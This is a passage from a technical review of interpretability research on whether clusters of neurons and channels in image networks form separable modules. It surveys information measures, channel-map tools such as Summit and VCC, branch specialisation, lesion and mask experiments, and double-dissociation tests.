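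For example, suppose u and v are random bits and a later neuron computes u + v. The sum has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the effective information is 1.5 bits. Each connection would transmit 1 bit if it were the only one, and the paper calls the total of 2 bits sensitivity. The 0.5-bit difference between sensitivity and effective information is degeneracy, which arises because one can't tell from a sum of 1 which input was on. When both inputs are random, u and v each share 0.5 bits with the sum, for a total of 1 bit. The other 0.5 bits of effective information are available only from both inputs together.

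Mattsson and colleagues use this last difference to measure joint effects. For XOR, it is correctly the full 1 bit. But it can be negative, for example when two later neurons both copy u, because the layer transmits 1 bit while the pairwise values add up to 2 bits. In a layer with both synergy and near-copies, their contributions can cancel out.

Their test networks were tiny. For MNIST, they shrank the images to five by five pixels, kept only the digits 0 to 4, and used two hidden layers of six neurons. Across three training runs, effective information changed most when the error was falling fastest, and joint effects grew larger than in networks trained on iris flower data. Even with ten million random samples per measurement, estimates of the full quantity converged only for layers of up to six neurons. With eight bins per neuron, the number of possible patterns rises from 262,144 for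 six neurons to about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 64.

### From neurons to clusters

Some of these methods would need less computation if each cluster were treated as a single unit. Finding one neuron's flow about a message in a layer of 64 means considering 2⁶³ sets of other neurons, but with six clusters there are only 32 sets. Partial information decomposition has 7,579 parts for five sources and over 7.8 million for six, so it is feasible for five clusters but not for 64 neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that if neurons are grouped into sets of d, the true value of their measure lies between the grouped value and d times that value. They tried this with random pairs of neurons, and it would work equally well with equal-sized clusters found by an algorithm.

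Grouping neurons doesn't remove the estimation problem, because a cluster of 13 neurons with eight values each has about 550 billion possible patterns, far more than any image dataset could cover. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of quantities to estimate. Its first measure adds up the information each source gives alone and divides the sum by the information all the sources give together. Its second adds up the information that would be lost if each source alone were missing and divides by the same total. XOR of three bits scores 0 on the first measure and 3 on the second, while three copies of the same bit score 3 on the first and 0 on the second.

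Neither measure requires a definition of redundancy, and the number of entropies needed grows only linearly with the number of sources. Gutknecht and colleagues found that the two measures had characteristic patterns across layers and over training in an image classifier and an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). But they note that the resources needed to estimate each entropy remain a separate difficulty.

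Cluster size also affects mutual information. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the mutual information between two groups of neurons in the same layer of a wide network with random weights. To a first approximation, it is proportional to the product of the groups' sizes and to the square of the layer's depth. The calculation covers variation across random networks, not across images, but it suggests comparing clusters with random groups of the same size from the same layer before calling their shared information high.

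Neuroscientists have similar difficulties with large recordings. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) makes the problem manageable by assuming that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. If the stimulus is an image's class, neurons that are near-copies of each other in a network trained with dropout would violate that assumption, because they vary together even among images of the same digit.

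The most flexible estimators are themselves neural networks. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, used one called MINE on whole groups of neurons in recurrent networks. It trains a function T that takes the activity of both groups and tries to make

(average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

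as large as possible. A real pair comes from the same moment, and a mismatched pair combines activity from different moments. If the groups are independent, T can't tell the pairs apart and the best score is zero. Otherwise, the highest possible score equals the mutual information, in units of 1.44 bits.

This avoids counting patterns, so it can handle clusters of many neurons. The simpler of the two kinds of network that Tomoda and colleagues studied also had random noise in every neuron, which helps to keep the true mutual information finite. Most trained MLPs and CNNs have no such noise when they classify an image. If two of their clusters each had a different activity pattern for every image, MINE's estimate would keep rising towards the logarithm of the number of images, given a powerful enough T, regardless of how much the clusters contribute to each other.

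## Maps of channel groups in image-recognition networks

Information measures become impractical for clusters of even a dozen neurons, and networks that recognise photographs have thousands of channels. Researchers have therefore mostly mapped these networks with cruder measures of dependence, but their maps include pictures of what each node responds to, from stripes and colours in early layers to dogs and trucks in late ones.

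### What joins two channels

Each pair of channels in successive layers has its own small grid of weights, called a kernel. To compute channel j, the network slides one kernel over each channel of the layer before and adds up the results:

Y_j = Σ_i X_i * K_ij,

where X_i is the grid of values in earlier channel i, K_ij is the kernel that joins it to channel j, and * stands for the sliding weighted sum. The influence of one channel on another is therefore a whole grid of contributions, one per position, and a map has to reduce this grid to a single number. Suppose channel P contributes 5 at one position and 0 at eight others, while channel Q contributes 1 at all nine. P has the larger maximum (5 against 1), but Q has the larger sum (9 against 5), so the choice of summary decides which of them gets the thicker edge.

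The rest of the architecture also affects which links matter. Pooling layers shrink the picture, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If a block holds 3, 1, 0 and 2, a channel that raises the 1 to 2.5 has no effect on later layers, however large its weights. In networks with skip connections, a map that joins only neighbouring layers will miss some direct links.

InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), the network in many of these studies, has nine blocks that each split into four parallel branches and then rejoin. Inside a block, a channel in one branch can't affect a channel in another, so a map has no links between them. Some branches contain two convolutions where others contain one, so mapping a block requires comparing one-step routes with two-step routes.

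### Channels that respond to the same classes

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presented CNNVis, a tool for engineers who want to see why a network works or fails. CNNVis groups the neurons of a layer by their average activation on each class. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, each neuron gets a list of ten averages, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means groups neurons with similar lists. The team assumed that neurons with similar activations have similar roles, but this assumption can fail. A wheel detector and a windscreen detector would both have high averages for cars and trucks and low ones for animals, so they could end up in the same cluster. Users can also move neurons by hand, and one expert dragged a colour detector out of a cluster of stripe detectors.

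An edge between two clusters has two values, the mean of the positive weights and the mean of the negative ones. A single mean would hide strong links of opposite sign, since weights of 0.9 and −0.9 average to zero. CNNVis leaves out edges with small weights unless the user asks for them.

The evaluation consisted of case studies by experts who had helped to design the tool. In one, training had stalled with a high error. The map showed that most weights were negative, which held most ReLU neurons at zero, and a neuron stuck at zero gets no weight updates. The expert added batch normalisation, and the network reached an error of 9.43%, compared with 11.33% for the team's standard network. The improvement fits the diagnosis, but batch normalisation helps many networks to train. The diagnosis also relied on the signs of the weights and the neurons stuck at zero, not on the connections between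 clusters.

Another case study compared networks of different depths. Reducing the number of convolutional layers from ten to seven produced more clusters that mixed trucks with cars in the last layers, and raised the error slightly, to 11.94%. A network with 20 layers had an error of 14.77%, and several of its successive layers had almost entirely positive weights. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged, so these layers together computed something close to one linear step. A map would show a long chain of dependencies there, although a single layer could compute nearly the same function.

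Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*, scaled this kind of mapping up to InceptionV1 and drew a separate map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Summit doesn't group channels. Its nodes are single channels, which it selects for each class as follows:

1. For each picture, take the highest value that each channel reaches anywhere in the picture. Record the strongest channels in each layer until they account for 3% of the layer's total.
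2. For each pair of channels in successive layers, take the highest value in the grid of contributions. Count the pictures in which the earlier channel is among the five strongest influences on the later one. A two-step route through an Inception branch gets the lower of its two counts.
3. Rank the channels with PageRank, using the counts from both steps, and show the top channels in each layer until they hold 7.5% of its total score.

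Summit selects the highest contribution, so a channel that mostly suppresses another hardly ever appears among its top influences. Summit's maps therefore show almost no inhibition, whereas CNNVis displays strong negative weights.

In the best-known result, the early layers of the map for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, contain detectors for fingers, hands and people but none for fish or water. Detectors for fish bodies and scales first appear in a middle layer, and the map joins them with the people detectors in a feature that resembles hands holding a fish. The team checked the training pictures of tench and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The map for the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage handling, contains no people detectors.

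This is good evidence that the people channels are active on pictures of tench, but they would be active on any picture of a person. Hohman and colleagues did not switch these channels off to see whether the network would still recognise the fish. They also removed five channels from all the maps, including one that responds to the picture's frame, because these appeared in many classes without an apparent meaning. They didn't test whether the network needs those five channels.

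### Channels that respond in the same places

In 2021 Park and colleagues introduced NeuroCartography, another system for InceptionV1, which added automatic grouping of channels. For each channel, it collects the 200 ImageNet pictures that activate the channel most. The overlap s between two channels is the number of pictures in both collections divided by the number in at least one. To avoid comparing every pair, a hashing method sorts channels into buckets, and two channels share a bucket with probability 1 − (1 − s³)²⁰⁰⁰. This filter is loose, since two channels with only 36 of their 200 pictures in common have an 86% chance of sharing a bucket.

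A channel for cars and a channel for roads will often pass the earlier, looser filter together, since cars and roads appear in the same pictures. NeuroCartography then separates such pairs by checking where in a picture each channel is active and grouping only channels whose active areas largely overlap. A large overlap in one of up to 100 sampled pictures is enough to group two channels. This step also separated detectors for curves at different angles, which the looser filter had put together.

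The weight of the edge between two clusters is the average of Summit-style counts over all pairs of channels. Averaging can hide a strong link between two channels. If one of 100 pairs has a count of 1,000 and the rest have counts of zero, the edge has a weight of only 10.

NeuroCartography can also trace a "concept cascade". The user picks a cluster, and the system sets its channels to 1 at every position, without an input picture, and lets the activity spread forward through the network's weights. A "dog face" cluster, for example, activates later clusters for furry dog faces and some for bears. This intervention shows which later clusters the chosen cluster can activate, but the conditions differ from normal use. A real dog face doesn't activate a channel evenly across the whole picture, and many other channels are active at the same time.

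The team tested whether people find the clusters coherent. They collected 3,374 judgements from 244 online workers, who saw example patches for six channels and picked out those that belonged together. Some sets contained five channels from one cluster and an intruder. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's clusters and 6.1% for clusters that researchers had picked by hand. The corresponding rate for sets of random channels was 30.6%. The automatic clusters therefore look nearly as coherent as hand-picked ones, but the study tested only the nodes of the map, not the edges.

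### Concepts spread over many channels

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses patterns of activity across all the channels of a layer as nodes, instead of single channels, because one channel can take part in several concepts and one concept can involve many channels. VCC starts with 50 pictures of a class. It divides each picture into regions with similar features, beginning at the last layer and subdividing the regions for each earlier layer. It then runs each region through the network separately, averages each channel's activity, and uses k-means to sort the regions of each layer, rather than its neurons, into 25 clusters. It discards small clusters and uses the centre of each remaining cluster as a node.

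The map for "tow truck" in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, shows how such concepts combine:

- In the first layer, one concept covers slanted patterns and another covers the colour brown. Both feed a second-layer concept for slanted green and brown patterns.
- In the eighth layer, one concept covers wheels and another covers asphalt. They feed a ninth-layer concept for a wheel on the road.
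- The last layer has one concept for the truck and one for its surroundings, such as the road, trees, people or the car on tow. Both have strong edges to the class.

To compute an edge, VCC trains a linear classifier to tell the earlier concept's regions from random pictures, which gives a direction for that concept in the earlier layer. For every region in the later concept, it calculates whether a small step in this direction would bring the later layer's activity closer to the later concept's centre. The edge weight is the share of regions for which it would. A weight of 0.5 is what unrelated concepts would give, and the method drops edges that don't differ significantly from it. (The printed formula counts steps that increase the distance, so it appears to lack a minus sign.)

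This kind of edge weight measures how consistent an influence is, not how large. If the step helps slightly in 90 of 100 regions, the weight is 0.9. If it helps a lot in 60 and hurts slightly in the other 40, the weight is 0.6.

VCC had better quantitative checks than the earlier systems. To test the nodes, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one concept per layer, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. To test the edges, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class. This average correlated positively with the class scores that the network gave to the concept's regions.

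Depth could explain part of that correlation. In ResNet-50, the average region covers 4% of the picture at the first of the four layers studied and 48% at the last. Larger regions probably get higher class scores because they show more of the object. Edges from the last layer to the class are also stronger than most. If the comparison pools concepts from all layers, late concepts will score highly on both measures even if the edges between earlier layers are meaningless.

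### Where the maps agree

| System | Node | Edge between layers | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNVis | Neurons with similar averages for each class | Mean positive and mean negative weight | Case studies by experts |
| Summit | One channel, selected for a class | Number of pictures in which one channel strongly influences another | Examples |
| NeuroCartography | Channels active in the same places | Average of such counts | Human judgements of clusters |
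| VCC | Similar picture regions | Share of regions in which one concept promotes another | Suppressing concepts, class scores |

All four systems find colours, edges and textures in early layers, parts in middle layers, and objects or whole scenes near the output. In all four, different classes share early nodes and diverge later. Summit's maps for black bears and brown bears, for instance, share many channels in the middle layers, then split into separate detectors for black and brown fur and faces. Several maps also include context that helps to identify the class, such as people for the tench and the road for the tow truck.

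The agreement is less independent than it looks because Summit and NeuroCartography study the same network and share some developers and much of their method. The researchers also expected to find a hierarchy. Hohman and colleagues present their maps as a way to give concrete form to a common belief about hierarchical features.

Summit shows very few important channels in early layers, whereas VCC finds more concepts in early layers than in late ones, with on average 10.4, 8.0, 5.1 and 3.0 in the four layers of ResNet-50. Summit counts channels and VCC counts concepts, and both counts depend on the selection rule. VCC's method also creates more regions in earlier layers by design, so it has more to cluster there.

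The average strength of VCC's edges changes little through most of ResNet-50, then jumps to 0.92 at the last step, where the formula switches to measuring an effect on the class score instead of closeness to a later concept. So the maps support a general progression from simple to complex features, but they don't support a particular number of groups per layer or the claim that dependencies get stronger with depth.

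### Branches that specialise

Researchers can study groups of channels without a clustering algorithm in networks with parallel branches, because the designers have already fixed the groups. AlexNet (2012) had two branches in its first two layers so that it could train on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white detectors for edges and stripes, and the other learned colour detectors. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same split appears when AlexNet is retrained from scratch, when other networks have branches in their first layers, and when the training images show places instead of objects.

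They found similar sorting deeper in InceptionV1. In an early block, all nine detectors for colour versus black and white are in a branch with only 32 of the block's 256 channels. If the detectors were scattered at random, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 100 million. In the next block, all 30 curve-related channels are in a branch with 96 of the 480 channels, and the chance of that is below 1 in 10²⁰. They may have noticed these categories only after looking at many channels, but even a million attempts to find a pattern would be unlikely to produce the colour result by luck.

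Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation reinforces itself during training. If the start of a branch happens to learn a few curve detectors, the end of the branch can use them, which makes it more useful for the start to learn others. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) seeks to explain mathematically why this happens even without a mechanism that assigns inputs to branches.

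Kernel size could instead explain the specialisation. The specialised branches in InceptionV1 use five-by-five kernels, while neighbouring branches use smaller ones, and a larger kernel may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the five-by-five branches of two neighbouring blocks specialise in different things, one in colour and the other in curves, although the two blocks contain similar features.

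Later evidence weakens this reply. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined five later blocks and found specialisation in each, mostly in the five-by-five branch. Similar features tended to appear in branches with the same kernel size from block to block, as one would expect if kernel size matters. Bozoukov also traced a circuit that seems to connect the five-by-five branches of successive blocks. This dependency between groups would not be built into the architecture, since each block rejoins its branches before the next one begins.

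Similar groups may exist in networks without branches. Voss and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, to find the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The team therefore predicted that a network with four branches instead of two would also sort features by fineness of detail. They trained such a network, and its branches divided features by both colour and detail.

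The successful prediction is stronger evidence than the decomposition. In a table with no negative entries, the leading pattern tends to reflect how strongly each neuron connects overall. Unless the team centred the weights first, colour neurons might stand apart just because their weights are larger or smaller. The ImageNet networks in the earlier n-cut tests also scored only slightly better than their shuffled versions, so any hidden groups are probably only partly separate. Branches seem to strengthen ordinary networks' weak tendency to form such groups.

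### When a map shows only the strongest edges

A complete map of a large CNN would be unreadable, so every system hides most of it. This can mislead readers when the network's behavior depends on many more edges than the strongest few, as *FlyHack* (2026) found in ten versions of a model of the fly's visual system. It measured the effect of each of the model's 604 connections separately, then kept only the top-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. The model needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce its normal response to at least six of eight moving patterns. A step-by-step search for sets of up to 60 connections found none that was enough in any of the ten versions.

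Replacing the other connections with average values for the same pattern, instead of zero, let information about the pattern leak in through the averages. The results looked much tidier, with the search succeeding in 16 of 20 cases and finding a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those successful sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. The same could happen when testing a small, readable map of a CNN, although the fly model's circuits may be less redundant than an image classifier's.

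Labels are another weak point, because people assign most of them after looking at a few pictures. The "hands holding fish" channel, for example, might respond to hands holding anything. *LINE* (2026) offers a better check, using AI models to propose a label for a neuron, then editing pictures to remove only the object the label names and measuring whether the neuron's activation falls. Its tests on a late layer of ResNet-50 support the labels. The method can fail for abstract concepts that an image generator can't draw, and it shows what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects later layers.

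### Edges from lesions

More recent systems measure edges by intervention. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) set one channel to zero on a given picture and recorded how much the activation of each channel in the next layer fell. They drew an edge between two channels if the fall was unusually large and the channels shared enough of the pictures that activate them most strongly. Starting from the channels that respond most strongly to the given picture, they followed these edges forward until none remained, which often gave a dozen or more circuits per picture. The method counts only falls in activation, so it ignores inhibition, as Summit does.

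They then lesioned all the channels in a picture's circuits and compared the damage with that from equally many other channels. The figures are average class scores for 100 ImageNet pictures:

| Network | Intact | Circuit channels off | Random channels off | Channels outside the circuits off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
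| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that matter, but part of the gap could arise because the method starts from highly active channels, and zeroing these disturbs the network more than zeroing quiet ones. A comparison with equally active channels outside the circuits would settle this. The test also provides little evidence about which edges are right, because the damage stayed largely the same when Kwon and colleagues changed the threshold for drawing an edge.

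In a more direct test of the edges in the last block of ResNet-50, deleting the top-ranked edges steadily reduced performance and restoring them improved it. An older gradient-based method did slightly better. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate and 70% preferred the circuits to VCC's concepts. However, people can't see whether a connection carries a signal.

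Interventions are especially useful for explaining mistakes. Kowal and colleagues used VCC to trace ResNet-50's misclassification of a tricycle as a rickshaw to the tricycle's folding hood and the background. They inferred this from the map without testing whether the answer would change if those concepts were removed. Kwon and colleagues studied a small black dog that ResNet-50 had classified as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit for soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did doubling the activity of a circuit for black, dog-like objects.

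In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) compared several formulas for the edges between concepts spread over many channels. They inserted or deleted concepts in one layer and measured the effect in another. Integrated gradients, which adds up a concept's effect as its activity rises from a baseline to its actual value, gave the most faithful ranking across ResNet-50, VGG-16 and vision transformers. But *FlyHack*'s median was 320 connections whether it ranked them by integrated gradients or by their true individual effects, so even a perfect ranking of single edges may not yield a small set that works by itself.

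These newer tests concern single channels or concepts. An equivalent test for two clusters of channels in successive layers would cut only the connections between them, as in an MLP, by setting the kernels that join them to zero. CNNVis, Summit, NeuroCartography and VCC all lack such a test.

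## Whether clusters of neurons do separate jobs

A map of clusters is most useful if each node has a job that an analyst can name. People wrote most of the labels on the channel maps. To avoid relying on human judgement, Hod and colleagues devised two tests that a program can run on any division of a network into clusters.

### Importance and coherence

The tests start from an ideal modular network, in which every subtask is necessary for good performance, only one cluster carries out each subtask, and no cluster carries out more than one. If the first two conditions hold, removing a cluster should hurt performance, because no other part can take over its subtask. Hod and colleagues call such a cluster important. If the third holds, a cluster's neurons should respond to related features of the input, which makes the cluster coherent.

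They measured importance as the loss of accuracy from lesioning a layer cluster, and they measured coherence in three ways:

- Class range: lesion the layer cluster, record the loss of accuracy for each class, and subtract the smallest loss from the largest. A cluster that served only pictures of horses would have a wide range.
- Visualisation score: adjust an artificial picture step by step to push the cluster's neurons as far from zero as possible (before ReLU), then add up their absolute values. A high score means that a single picture can drive the whole cluster.
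- Output entropy: run that picture through the network and measure how uncertain the predicted class is. Low entropy ties the cluster to a particular class.

The team compared each layer cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They ranked the 20 scores, converted a rank of r into p = (r − 0.5)/20, and averaged −ln p over all the layer clusters in a network to get a "Fisher statistic". This statistic would average 0.98 if the clusters were no better than random groups. A cluster that ranks first contributes 3.69, and one that ranks last contributes 0.03, so a network with half its clusters first and half last scores 1.86. A high value therefore means that some clusters rank well above random groups, even if the typical cluster doesn't.

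The team used a second figure to describe the typical cluster: the average across clusters of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a cluster's score and μ is the average score of its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.05 means the cluster's score is about 10% higher than its random groups' average.

### Coherent by feature, not by class

The team tested MLPs and small CNNs trained on MNIST, VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and three pretrained ImageNet networks. They clustered each network by its weights and also by its activity, using squared Spearman correlations between neurons. The table shows the results for clusters found in the network as a whole. The last column describes the typical cluster, and the others are Fisher statistics.

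| Network | Clustered by | Importance | Visualisation score | Class range | Output entropy | Importance, typical cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Weights | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| MLP, MNIST | Activity | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
| CNN, MNIST | Weights | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| CNN, MNIST | Activity | 1.73 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 | 1.46 | 2.12 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
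| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activity | 1.40 | 2.34 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 | 1.72 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activity | 1.89 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | 1.91 | – | 1.03 | – |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Activity | – | 1.87 | – | 1.10 | – |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 | – | 1.13 | – | 0.93 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Activity | 1.30 | – | 0.92 | – | 0.98 |

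The team also clustered each layer separately, which gave lesion results for 20 combinations of network and method. The Fisher statistic for importance was above 0.98 in all 20, but in 13 the typical layer cluster mattered less than random groups did. The clustering finds a few groups that the network depends on heavily, along with many unremarkable ones.

The visualisation scores were also higher than chance almost everywhere, though often only slightly. In the two ImageNet VGG networks, the typical cluster scored roughly 8% to 20% higher than random groups. The two class-based measures gave almost no evidence that clusters do separate jobs. In all 20 combinations, the typical layer cluster had a narrower class range than random groups, meaning that the damage from losing it was spread more evenly over the classes.

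A group of neurons can do one specific job for many classes. Curve detectors, for example, detect curves in dogs, wheels and teapots. Hod and colleagues give another example from MLPs that add two digits shown side by side. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture, whatever the digit, while random groups were less selective. Looking for modules by checking which class each cluster serves would miss this division of labour.

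The team found no clear difference overall between weights and activity as a basis for clustering, which is encouraging for weight-based methods because they need no data. The one large exception was the visualisation score for VGG on CIFAR-10, where activity-based clusters had statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weight-based clusters. A single image activated the typical activity-based cluster about twice as strongly as a random group of neurons.

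Groups of nearly identical neurons may explain the exception. The team trained these VGG networks with dropout, which Lange and colleagues had found to produce such groups in MLPs. An image that activates one neuron in such a group activates them all, so the group would get a high visualisation score without performing a real subtask.

Hod and colleagues recognised the problem and retrained the networks without dropout or an L2 penalty. The importance statistic fell for weight-based clusters (from 1.50 to 1.27 and from 1.15 to 0.94) and rose slightly for activity-based ones (from 1.40 to 1.48 and from 1.56 to 1.76), so importance doesn't come only from copies. The retraining doesn't show whether the same is true of coherence, because the visualisation figures printed for the new networks are identical to the lesion figures, apparently by mistake.

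Hod and colleagues acknowledge that neither test identifies a cluster's subtask or how the cluster relates to others. The tests can help choose the nodes of a dependency map, but establishing the edges requires other evidence, such as the effects of lesioning two clusters together.

### Masks that isolate a subtask

One can also work in the other direction, starting from a known subtask and searching for the part of the network that performs it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with masks, which mark each weight as kept or removed. Their procedure has four steps:

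1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a number l, so that the probability of keeping it is 1/(1 + e^(−l)). All the probabilities start at 0.9.
3. Run the network on examples of the subtask alone, drawing at random which weights to keep each time. Adjust the l values to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σ l, which pushes unneeded weights out.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

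A mask only keeps or removes weights, because changing their sizes could give the network abilities it didn't have before. But removing weights also changes what a network does, so the weights a mask keeps are enough for a subtask but not necessarily the ones the intact network relies on. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted the masks, keeping only the weights each mask had removed. If the network can still do subtask 2 but not subtask 1 when the mask for subtask 1 is inverted, then subtask 1 has weights of its own.

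They chose weights over neurons because they regard a neuron as little more than a wire. Two subtasks can send signals through the same neuron but compute them with different weights. Dividing the network into clusters of neurons would then make the two computations look shared when they are separate.

### Separate weights, but little reuse

The first experiment tested whether different operations use different weights. The network received two numbers from 0 to 99 and an instruction to add or multiply them, modulo 100. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With only the addition weights in place, the feedforward network tended to add when instructed to multiply. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended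 to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

The second experiment tested for reuse. The network had to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Since the operation is identical, one adding module could in principle serve both. To make sharing possible in the feedforward network, the team presented one pair of numbers at a time. These are the accuracies with different sets of weights:

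| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything outside that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Both kinds of network had learned addition twice. Which weights a network used depended more on where the numbers entered and left than on the operation it performed on them. A sequence of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, gave a similar result. The networks could have relearned the first layer and reused the rest, but they shared few weights between tasks until no free ones were left.

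Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring data from two places into the same form and send the results to different places. An ordinary network has to do this routing with the same kind of weights that transform the data, and training seldom produces a network that does so.

Patil and colleagues recovered reused subfunctions from pruned networks, but their case was easier because a single result went to several places. In double addition, reuse would require one part to handle two different sets of inputs. Two chains of clusters with no link between them in a dependency map may therefore still do the same job.

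The team also searched CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 for weights used for only one class. They trained a mask on nine classes, leaving the output layer unmasked, and tested the network on all ten. Accuracy fell sharply on the omitted class but only slightly on the other nine. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

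This can be consistent with the finding that clusters aren't specific to classes, because a class could have its own weights scattered across many clusters. The mask search used information about which class to leave out, whereas Hod and colleagues' clustering used no information about classes. The search was also biased towards its result, because lowering the score for a class that never appears reduces the training error. The weights the mask removed may therefore have been shared ones that happened to matter most for recognising aeroplanes.

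### Functions spread over many neurons

The tests so far remove neurons or single weights. Saha and colleagues argue that neurons can be the wrong units even in a network whose functions are separate. Suppose one task needs a quantity a, another needs b, and two neurons carry both:

- If h₁ = a and h₂ = b, each neuron serves one task. This is unit-level modularity.
- If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, silencing either neuron harms both tasks. The directions that carry a and b are still at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. This is orthogonal modularity.
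- If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, the two directions aren't at right angles and no rotation will separate them. A general linear map can, since a = h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂. This is linear modularity.

Each kind includes the ones before it. Saha and colleagues also limited how far a linear map could stretch the activity and kept a remainder for anything that belongs to neither task.

Neuropsychologists call the two-way effect that Saha and colleagues look for, where each of two lesions harms one task and spares the other, a double dissociation. The score is

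DDI = min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), or zero if this is negative,

where s₁ and s₂ are the losses on the intended tasks and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the other ones.

One recurrent network receives noisy information about motion and colour and has to report whichever one a signal indicates. Its accuracy is 87.2% on both. Removing the motion part lowers accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, and removing the colour part lowers it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The intended losses in accuracy are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so DDI is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Dividing the neurons into sets, or rotating the axes first, gave scores near zero.

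The main comparison used recurrent networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 small tasks. Some had the activation function softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others had tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two tasks with nothing in common, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli:

| Activation function | Neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
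|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The scores by neuron come from ranking neurons by how much their activity varies in each task. The score of 0.08 mentioned earlier comes from a search for a better set of neurons in the tanh network. Both networks perform the same tasks with over 95% accuracy, but clusters of neurons would reveal the separation only in the softplus network. Most MLPs and CNNs in clustering research use ReLU, which is much closer to softplus than to tanh. This is mildly encouraging for neuron clusters, although it is an analogy from small recurrent networks.

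A flexible enough search might find a separation even where none exists, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on ten of the motion-and-colour networks. The learned maps had an average DDI of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. This difference suggests that the separation exists in the networks.

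They also found that a direction in a network's activity can predict a signal well but have little effect on the network's accuracy. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal accounted for 77% of its variance, and the one for colour accounted for 76%. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### When one task contains another

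The separations disappeared when the tasks overlapped. Choosing the stronger stimulus after a delay requires the ordinary comparison plus memory. For the delayed and ordinary comparison tasks, the highest DDI at any setting was 0.05 with softplus and 0.00 with tanh. It was just as low for a pair in which one task added a cue about which stimuli to ignore.

Saha and colleagues count these as pairs without modular structure and use them to show that their method doesn't always succeed. But a double dissociation isn't a fair test of such pairs. Suppose a network had two perfectly separate modules, one that stores stimuli and feeds another that compares them. Removing the comparison module would ruin both tasks, so there would be no part whose removal harmed the simple task but spared the delayed one, and DDI would be zero. The test is poor at detecting modules that depend on each other, though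 it can detect modules that work in parallel.

### Content and style in image networks

For larger networks, the study used pictures that each show one of 100 scenes in one of 100 artistic styles. Saha and colleagues looked for one part of a late layer's activity that represents the scene (the content) and another that represents the style. To check how well the two were separated, they found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours within each part. The style score is the share of same-style neighbours in the style part divided by their share in the content part. The content score is calculated the same way, using same-scene neighbours and with the two parts swapped. A score of 1 means no separation.

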